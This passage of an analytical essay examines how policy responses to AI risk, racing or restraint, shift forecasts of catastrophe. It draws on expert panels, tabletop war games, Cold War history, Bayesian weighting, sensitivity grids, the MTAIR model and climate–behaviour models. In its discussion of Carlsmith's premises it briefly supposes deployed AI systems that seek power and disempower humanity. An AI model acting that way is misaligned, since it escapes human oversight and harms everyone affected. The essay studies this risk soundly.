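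The panel is also small and carefully selected. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants, and the researchers chose the sceptics partly because they had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. Eleven forecasts from one group are not fully independent evidence. In both groups, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people who shared the group's views would change their minds.

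### When people play the governments

In tabletop exercises, people role-play the decisions that forecasters have to guess. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses policies and divides up its AI research, possibly in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

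Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from groups including AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players had expert knowledge of the field.

Racing was normal in the games, and a race between companies almost always developed when they published their research. In most games, governments also competed through the companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, and players often defected from these agreements. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe these frequencies in words, so a forecaster can't derive precise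 odds from them.

No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments about safety, so one might have expected them to be more cautious than real executives.

The game's rules may still explain much of the racing. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Each team had its own victory conditions, and the contest was implicitly zero-sum. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, which left teams less time to build trust. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each of them in private whether it would comply or try to defect. Real leaders can cheat too, but they may not have anyone prompting them to consider it. Players also had less reason to avoid gambling on an unsafe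 system, since they could lose only a game.

The players also understood some of the people they represented better than others. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as serious about safety, but this is mainly evidence of what Western players think of China. Even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

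Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators who recorded these patterns had designed the game, ruled on players' moves and shared their experiences with one another. The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence depends on memory.

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts even closer to a race, with every round beginning after China has stolen the leading American model. According to the project's *About Us*, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, and past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most rounds end with superintelligence. The results can show what players do after such a theft, but not how likely countries are to get into that position.

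Games are better for finding the branches a forecast should include than for estimating their probabilities. For example, an attack by a losing side deserves consideration even if the games overstate how likely it is. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires a guarantee that the losing countries will keep their independence, because without one those countries may see the winner's AI as a threat to their survival. A forecast that includes only "treaty" and "no treaty" could miss this condition.

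Comparisons between games could also be more informative than the overall frequency of racing. Organisers could run the same crisis with and without a guarantee of independence, randomly assigning players to each version. If 80% of the games without the guarantee ended in a race, compared with 50% of those with it, the difference would be some evidence that the guarantee makes racing less likely, since both versions share the same artificial rules. Neither figure should be used as a real-world probability.

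### Alarm about nuclear weapons

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by looking at decisions governments made when the stakes were real. In the panel study, a concerned participant cited the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that efforts to control nuclear weapons had been inadequate. The participant added that attempts to stop the weapons from spreading had some effect, but they spread anyway.

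Alarm about a rival's progress led quite directly to racing after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, and both countries had tested thermonuclear devices by the end of 1953.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is harder to classify. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and, together with Britain, had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the Soviet Union greatly expanded its force of long-range missiles over the rest of the decade. By the time the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, both had far more long-range missiles than in 1962.

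A forecaster who assessed the reaction to the crisis after one year would probably call it restraint. After five years it would look more like racing, and after ten years like a mixture. The same problem would arise after a frightening AI incident if companies adopted safety rules within months while governments began programmes that took years to produce results. Forecasters need to choose the assessment period before they look at what happened, and allow for responses that count as both racing and restraint.

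Historical cases also make the responses that happened to work look more reliable than they were. Nobody would study the Cuban missile crisis as an example of successful restraint if it had ended in full nuclear war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict in 1962 and 1983. If one person's choice could have changed the outcome, a good outcome is weak evidence that the next crisis will also end well.

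### Estimating a weight from a few cases

In an invented example, a forecaster finds six past alarms that seem relevant to AI, of which two led mainly to racing and four to restraint. The forecaster could report a racing weight of 2/6, or 33%, but six cases are too few to give much confidence in that figure.

A *beta distribution* represents uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Starting with a = b = 1 makes every racing weight from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each racing case then adds 1 to a, and each case of restraint adds 1 to b:

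racing weight ~ Beta(1 + racing cases, 1 + restraint cases)

Starting from a uniform prior, two cases of racing and four of restraint give the weight on racing a Beta(3, 5) distribution, which has a mean of 37.5%. There is a 90% chance that the true weight lies between 13% and 66%. A case with elements of both, such as the Cuban missile crisis, can add half a point to each parameter.

This calculation treats the six cases as independent, which they rarely are. Several may involve the same two countries, the same leaders, or officials who learned from the previous crisis. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

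n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the six cases are worth only three, so the forecaster should count one racing case and two of restraint. The table also shows what 60 independent cases in the same proportions would achieve.

| Evidence | Distribution | Mean racing weight | 90% range | Headline probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 5–95% | 16.7% |
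| Six cases, correlation 0.2 | Beta(2, 3) | 40% | 10–75% | 13.9% |
| Six independent cases | Beta(3, 5) | 37.5% | 13–66% | 13.2% |
| Sixty independent cases | Beta(21, 41) | 33.9% | 24–44% | 12.2% |

The last column uses the earlier example, in which the baseline risk is 10%, racing raises it to 30.8% and restraint lowers it to 2.7%. It assumes that either racing or restraint always happens. If uncertainty about the weight is unrelated to the risks in the two branches, the headline probability depends only on the mean weight, so the wide ranges don't raise it by themselves. The ranges show how much better evidence could change the headline probability. Across the range for six independent cases, that probability runs from about 6% to 21%.

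The same formula applies to tabletop exercises. If the correlation between games is 0.2, 43 games carry less information than five independent ones. Adding more games could never raise the equivalent number of independent games above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, because extra games can't remove the influence of shared rules and facilitators. Even independent games would provide evidence about how players behave, not how governments do.

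Starting with equal probabilities for every weight is a judgement. Another forecaster might start with Beta(2, 8), a racing weight of 20% held about as firmly as an estimate from ten cases. The six independent cases would raise that weight to 25% and give a headline probability of 9.7%, slightly below the baseline. The first forecaster publishes 13.2% from the same cases. The break-even weight in this example is 26%, so whether responses appear to raise or lower the risk depends on the forecaster's starting point.

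A seventh case wouldn't settle the matter. The first forecaster's headline probability would rise from 13.2% to 15.2% if the case led to racing and fall to 12.1%, still above the baseline, if it led to restraint. The second forecaster's probability would be 11.0% after racing and 9.3% after restraint, so one more case of racing would put that forecast above the baseline too.

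## Testing how much the direction of the response matters, and reporting it

Two forecasters used the same six historical cases, but one published a headline probability of 13.2% and the other 9.7%, on opposite sides of a 10% baseline. They differed only in how common they thought racing was before they looked at the cases. More evidence may eventually bring their estimates together. Until then, each can use *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an assumption and recalculating, to show readers how much the forecast depends on the direction of the response.

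### A switch for the sign

The forecaster first makes the sign an explicit switch with three settings: −1 for a response that lowers the risk, 0 for no response and +1 for a response that raises it. On the log-odds scale, with k as the size of the response,

log-odds of catastrophe = log-odds of the baseline + switch × ln k

With a 10% baseline and a k of 4, the −1, 0 and +1 settings give 2.7%, 10% and 30.8%. In the examples below, the −1 setting is labelled "restraint" and the +1 setting "racing", although restraint can raise the risk.

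Running all three settings before choosing weights is worthwhile, because the weights may not affect the decision. A regulator who would block a project at any risk above 1% would block it in all three cases. A regulator with a 20% limit would block it only under racing, and so needs to know how likely racing is. If no setting raises the result above the baseline, the model is one-sided and needs to be fixed first.

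In a model with several steps, one switch should control every step that the response affects. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his six premises multiply to 5.1%. The next table simplifies by treating that figure as the baseline with no policy response, and it uses invented values for how racing and restraint might change the probabilities of three premises.

| Premise | Restraint | No response | Racing |
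|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| The damage grows until humanity loses power | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Product of all six premises | 1.9% | 5.1% | 10.9% |

If racing and restraint are equally likely, the headline probability is 6.4%. A modeller who instead set each premise to its high or low value independently would get an average of exactly 5.1% and conclude that the response made no difference. That calculation mixes a racing world's deployment decisions with a restrained world's safety research. But a race would probably raise the probabilities of all three premises together, and their product is largest when all three are high.

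### A grid of weights and sizes

The next step is to vary the weight on racing and the size of the response together. This grid starts from a 10% baseline and assumes that either racing or restraint always happens. Racing multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the factor at the top of the column, and restraint divides them by it. Figures above the baseline are in bold.

| Weight on racing | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 10 |
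|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 8.3% | **11.4%** |
| 30% | 9.1% | 9.1% | **11.1%** | **16.6%** |
| 40% | 9.9% | **10.4%** | **13.9%** | **21.7%** |
| 50% | **10.6%** | **11.7%** | **16.7%** | **26.9%** |
| Break-even weight | 42% | 37% | 26% | 17% |

The boundary between plain and bold figures runs diagonally, so the direction depends on both the weight and the size. A 30% chance of racing lowers the forecast if responses are weak and raises it if they are strong. The weight also matters far more when responses are strong. Raising the weight from 20% to 50% adds 2.2 points in the first column and 15.5 in the last.

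Testing one assumption at a time can hide these effects. At a 30% weight, someone who compared factors of 1.5 and 2 would get 9.1% both times and might conclude that the size didn't matter. In the 10% row, the forecast falls as the factor grows to 4, then rises.

Racing and restraint may not have equally large effects, so a second grid can vary the size of each separately. Each entry is the break-even weight on racing, again from a 10% baseline.

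| | Restraint ÷ 2 | Restraint ÷ 4 | Restraint ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing × 2 | 37% | 47% | 52% |
| Racing × 4 | 19% | 26% | 30% |
| Racing × 10 | 10% | 15% | 17% |

The entries change more from top to bottom than from left to right because, when the baseline is low, racing can add more risk than restraint can remove. Forecasters with a low baseline will therefore usually learn more by studying how bad a race would be than by refining their estimate of how well a treaty would work. With a 90% baseline, they would usually learn more by refining the treaty estimate.

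### Effects that cancel on average

Large models have too many inputs for a grid, so modellers often summarise sensitivity with a chart or an index. These can miss the effect of a policy whose direction is uncertain.

A *tornado chart* has a bar for each input, showing how much the result changes when that input goes from a low to a high value and the others stay at their defaults. If the sign switch is at 0 by default, changing the size of the response has no effect, so the bar for size has no length. The chart would make it look as if the forecaster could ignore the size.

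*Sobol indices* measure how much each input contributes to the variance of the result when all the inputs vary at once. An input's *first-order index* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned only that input's value. Its *total index* is the share that would remain, on average, if one learned the values of all the other inputs, so it includes effects that depend on combinations of inputs.

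Suppose a policy would lower the risk from 20% to 10% in half of all worlds and raise it from 20% to 30% in the other half, and governments have an even chance of adopting it. The average risk is 20% whether or not they adopt it. Learning whether they did therefore doesn't change the average, and the first-order index for adoption is zero.

Adoption's total index is 25/50, or one half. The 50 is the average variance of the risk, which is 100 (in squared percentage points) when governments adopt the policy and zero when they don't. The 25 is the variance that would remain if one already knew whether the policy was harmful or helpful. The risk would be 30% with a harmful policy, 10% with a helpful one, and 20% if governments didn't adopt it, so the variance is 25 in either case.

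| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Whether governments adopt the policy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the policy helps or harms | 0.5 | 1 |

An analyst who dropped every input with a first-order index near zero would remove the policy from the model. This can happen even when the effects don't cancel exactly. If the policy helps in 60% of worlds instead of 50%, adoption's first-order index rises only to 0.02, while its total index is 0.51.

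The total index can be large even if the policy doesn't change the headline probability. In this example, the probability stays at 20% whether or not anyone adopts the policy, because the effect is symmetric in percentage points. An effect that was symmetric on the odds scale would raise the average. The indices describe only spread, so forecasters also need to report the average for each switch setting. The usual calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, which is false if governments adopt the policy mostly where it helps, or mostly where it harms.

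### What existing AI models varied

Two quantitative studies of AI catastrophe have looked closely at uncertainty, and both built on Carlsmith's chain of premises. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive model of the chain, built by the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR). Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or use those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose answers imply a median risk of 9.15%.

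MTAIR then replaced each probability with a bell-curve distribution on the log-odds scale. Its width can match the disagreement among the reviewers, or users can widen it step by step. When the curves are centred on Carlsmith's own estimates, widening them lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

The drop in the median comes from how the model frames the question, so it isn't evidence of lower risk. Take two premises that must both be true for a catastrophe, each independently and equally likely to deserve a probability of 20% or 80%. Their product has a mean of 25%, the same as for two premises at 50%, but its median is 16%. Now suppose that catastrophe happens unless people solve two problems, with the same uncertain chances of success. The mean probability of catastrophe is 75% and the median is 84%, so uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous.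 MTAIR calls the apparent paradox an illusion, because the mean gives the probability of catastrophe.

None of these variations changes whether a response helps or harms. MTAIR's version of the chain includes a step in which the human response to a disaster fails to stop the AI from taking over completely. Widening the curve for this step, as for others of its kind, explores how much the response might help but not whether it might do harm.

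The model does let users account for general doubts about the argument by giving weight to broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of doom. One consideration is *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a predicted disaster, partly because they confuse warnings with forecasts. MTAIR offers the avoidance of nuclear war between the Cold War rivals as evidence that people respond better than pessimists expect. But those rivals also responded to danger by building thousands of weapons. A correction for sleepwalk bias that only ever lowers the estimate assumes that people's responses will reduce the danger.

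MTAIR modelled only one detailed structure and left a comparison with others for later. One candidate for comparison was a model in which humanity survives only if technical alignment, deployment decisions and international coordination all go well. Participants in a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism but didn't want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. Running both structures would be better, and each would need its own sign switch.

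*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the contest essay with the 1.6% headline figure, tests that result in several ways. It repeats the simulation with only the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, and again with adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In these two versions, the share of simulated worlds with a risk below 3% falls from about half to 35–40%. The essay also confirms that the skew disappears when Carlsmith's estimates can vary by no more than 1%.

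The only structural test shortened the chain to four uncertain steps by merging some that seemed redundant. Very low risks became rarer, while the geometric mean barely changed. This supports the essay's claim about multiplying uncertain steps, but the shortened model is the same argument with fewer parts. The author admits that the structural analysis is "very limited", because a literature search found only one model with explicit steps and probabilities, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews of it.

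Two of the essay's other admissions matter more for responses. The author assigns each step's probability separately, a method that fails if the steps are correlated, as they would be if one race affected several of them. The author also mentions a harm from restraint that the model leaves out. Governments could slow AI research, and a pandemic could then kill everyone because nobody had the AI that could have found a cure. Those deaths would not count as an AI catastrophe in most forecasts, even though the response to AI risk would have caused them.

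### Climate models that include people

Standard climate projections have the same gap, and climate researchers have gone further in addressing it. Most of these projections take future emissions as given, although people may change their emissions as the weather gets worse. *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage et al., 2018) joins a model of human behaviour to C-ROADS, an existing climate model, so that each influences the other.

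In each simulated year, the temperature determines how many extreme weather events are likely. People notice events that exceed what they have become used to, and gradually forget them. The remembered events shape how risky climate change seems and how people feel about cutting emissions. Their behavior also depends on *social norms* (what they think others do or approve of) and *perceived control* (how able they feel to act). Their emissions affect the next year's temperature.

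The team ran 766,656 combinations, varying both the structure of the model and its numerical values. They tried three curves for how people react to extreme events. With the logistic curve, people react strongly to the first few extra events and little to later ones. With the cubic curve, they barely react at first and then react strongly. The third, a straight line, falls in between. Responses could be easily reversible, such as driving less, or lasting, such as insulating homes or changing regulations.

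| Version of the model | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| C-ROADS alone | 4.9°C |
| All versions with behaviour | 3.4–6.2°C |
| Logistic reaction | 3.4–6.2°C |
| Linear reaction | 3.4–5.9°C |
| Cubic reaction | 3.6–5.2°C |
| Only easily reversed responses | 4.8–5.0°C |
| C-ROADS alone, varying the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide | 2.9–6.4°C |

The results fall on both sides of 4.9°C, so the model is two-sided. Behaviour produced a range of 2.8°C, not much smaller than the 3.5°C from uncertainty about the physical climate. Beckage and his co-authors conclude that behaviour and the physical climate deserve similar research effort.

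To find out which inputs drove the results, the team used a *regression tree*, which repeatedly splits the runs into groups with different average temperatures. The hottest group, 3% of the runs, averaged 5.7°C, and the coolest, 4% of the runs, averaged 3.8°C. Both had the logistic curve, lasting responses and a fairly strong sense of control. These three settings made the response powerful, and the social norm determined its direction, favouring higher emissions in the hot group and lower emissions in the cool one. A list of average effects could have hidden this, since a sense of control makes the world cooler or hotter depending on the norm.

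The point where behaviour stopped helping was not in the middle of the scale either. When people felt able to act, warming stayed below the baseline even with a norm that leaned slightly towards emitting, apparently because the growing number of extreme events outweighed that norm.

The study has a clear weakness as a precedent for AI racing, where fear itself would drive the harmful response. In the study's model, fear of extreme weather mostly pushes people towards cutting emissions, and the hotter futures come from norms that favour emitting. The shares of runs also aren't probabilities, because they depend on how the team spaced its parameter values. A finer grid at one end would change the 3% in the hottest group.

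Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, dealt with part of this second problem by using historical data to rule out some combinations of parameters. They then simulated 100,000 futures in which public opinion, policy, technology costs and emissions affect one another. The futures fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 between 1.8°C and 3.6°C above the average for 1880–1910. The starting year and the emissions scenario differ from those in the earlier study, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

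Public perceptions of climate change, the future cost and effectiveness of clean technology, and the responsiveness of political institutions did most to explain the differences between futures. The model's no-policy baseline is a separate, published emissions scenario, so readers can see how far responses move emissions away from it. In most runs, responses bring emissions far below the baseline.

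Moore and colleagues also left the sign of one response open. A new climate policy can create industries that lobby for further policies, as the wind industry did in Texas, or it can provoke established companies into blocking the next step. The value of a single parameter determines whether each policy change makes the next one easier or harder. Where the literature reported both effects, the modellers let the simulations include both. Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* describes another feedback with opposing parts. Warming makes people use more energy for cooling, but a 2019 estimate found that its combined effect was to reduce emissions by about 3% per degree.

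AI forecasters could copy most of this design. They could test whether governments react to the first mild incident or only to a severe one, whether their reactions last, and whether an initial safety law builds support for the next one or prompts opponents to organise. They can't copy the historical filter, because there is no long record of AI policy and its effects on risk. Beckage and Lacasse, in *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, recommend using several models based on different theories of human behaviour, as climate scientists already do for the physics. That would be sensible for AI too, since relying on a single theory of how governments behave can determine whether the modelled policy response raises or lowers risk before any parameters are set.

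### When nobody can defend the weights

An ensemble of runs shows what could happen, but calculating a headline probability still requires weighting the runs. Grossi separates risk, where people have a sound basis for their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Political responses to AI look much more like uncertainty, so some would say that averaging over the two possible directions of the response produces a meaningless number.

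The case for averaging anyway is that decisions imply weights even if nobody states them. In the grid's column for a factor of 4, a government that acts as if responses will lower the risk is implicitly giving racing less than a 26% chance. Stating a weight at least lets others criticise it. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* also recommends using the mean for decisions and the spread around it to judge how much new information could change one's mind.

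A mean of 11.1% looks the same whether the 30% weight behind it comes from careful study or a guess. Forecasters can show the difference by publishing the range of means across the weights that seem reasonable. If those weights run from 20% to 40%, a factor of 4 gives a mean between 8.3% and 13.9%. The baseline lies inside that range, so the forecaster can't say whether responses will help on balance. With a factor of 1.5, the same weights give 8.4–9.9%, all below the baseline, and with a factor of 10 they give 11.4–21.7%, all above it. In those two cases the forecaster can state the direction without settling on a single weight.

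A range can also mislead. Allowing every weight from 0 to 100% gives a range of 2.7–30.8%, which is too wide to help choose a policy. Readers may also mistake a range over weights for a confidence interval, although it leaves out uncertainty about the baseline and the size of the response. Reporting the mean and the range together, with the weights used for each, avoids most of these problems.

*Robust decision making* is a method for people who have to choose a policy but can't agree on the odds. Analysts test each policy under many sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a policy that does tolerably well under every set. The table gives an invented example for a government that doesn't know whether a rival would follow its lead or exploit a slowdown. A policy's *regret* in each case is how much higher the risk is under that policy than under the best policy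 for that case.

| Policy | Rival follows | Rival exploits | Mean at equal odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down regardless | 4% | 22% | 13% | 12 points |
| Slow down only while inspectors confirm that the rival does too | 6% | 12% | 9% | 2 points |
| Carry on as before | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6 points |

The conditional slowdown is never the best policy in hindsight, but it is always within 2 points of the best. It also has the lowest average risk whenever the chance of exploitation is between 17% and 67%. Two advisers who put that chance at 25% and 60% could both recommend it without resolving their disagreement.

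The method has limitations. If the rival could fool the inspectors, so that the conditional policy carried a 25% risk under exploitation instead of 12%, that policy would be worse than an unconditional slowdown at every weight. Refusing to use probabilities can also mean ignoring good evidence. A government with strong grounds for putting the probability of exploitation at 5% would face a 4.9% risk from the unconditional slowdown and 6.3% from the conditional policy. Someone also has to decide which assumptions are plausible enough to test, which reintroduces a rough judgement of probability.

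*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* suggests preparing one strategy for high-risk worlds and another for low-risk worlds, instead of a single compromise, and spending heavily on finding out which world we are in. A government could do the same when the direction of a response is uncertain. It could prepare one plan for a rival that reciprocates and another for a rival that doesn't, as long as it would learn the difference early enough to switch.

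### If the probabilities are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write Normal Tech, would keep such forecasts out of public policy because they regard them as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that it isn't visible on the chart.

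A good track record doesn't show whose guess to trust, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score on the usual measures. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts with a standard logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

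Their objection is partly political. Governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict what people may do, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one. They accept that forecasts can be useful in research and to private companies, but they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This approach is similar to robust decision making.

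But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They leave the argument for that to a later essay. A reader named Englander replied in the comments that if the forecasts are as unreliable as the essay claims, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise the risk, and it isn't clear that leaving development unrestricted is the right default. Englander accepted their test for policies and proposed adding its counterpart, that a policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

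Englander is right that "likely to increase" is itself a forecast about a unique event. A partial defence is that someone can know the direction of an effect without knowing the level of risk. With a factor of 4 either way, the break-even weight is 20% at the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, 22% at the AI experts' 3%, and 27% at a risk of 12%. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on roughly how likely a restriction would have to be to backfire before it raised the overall risk. They would still need evidence of how likely it is to backfire and how badly, which is at least as scarce as evidence about the danger.

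Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, so the reasons why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk matter less. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to make a case, and it might justify leaving a technology unregulated until someone does. But it isn't evidence that regulation would raise the risk, so it gives forecasters no reason to put a high weight on backfire.

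### A reporting form

Another commenter on the same essay argued that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, so the probabilities are useless. One can imagine business as usual on climate change without any effort to cut emissions, but AI companies work on controllability anyway, because customers want systems that do what they ask. This is a good reason to describe the baseline in words. Calling the probabilities useless goes too far, because a baseline can include ordinary product safety and leave out only what people do because they fear a catastrophe. Forecasters will draw that line in different places, so readers need to see where each one drew it.

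The form below uses the grid's cell for a factor of 4 and a 30% weight on racing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | Loss of control to AI that permanently disempowers humanity, by 2100 |
| No-response baseline | 10%, with ordinary commercial rivalry and product safety but no change of course out of fear |
| Size of the response | Racing multiplies the odds by 4 and restraint divides them by 4 |
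| Risk under restraint | 2.7% |
| Risk under racing | 30.8% |
| Weights | Racing 30%, restraint 70%, no response 0% |
| Headline probability (mean) | 11.1% |
| Range of means | 8.3–13.9%, for racing weights of 20–40% |
| Break-even weight on racing | 26% |
| Link between the response and the underlying danger | Assumed to be none |

The weight on racing is only four points above break-even, so this forecaster should publish 11.1% without claiming to know that responses will make things worse. Readers who disagree can substitute their own weight, since each extra percentage point on racing adds about 0.28 points to the headline probability. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that nobody responds, and keeps the same ratio of racing to restraint, would get 10.6%.
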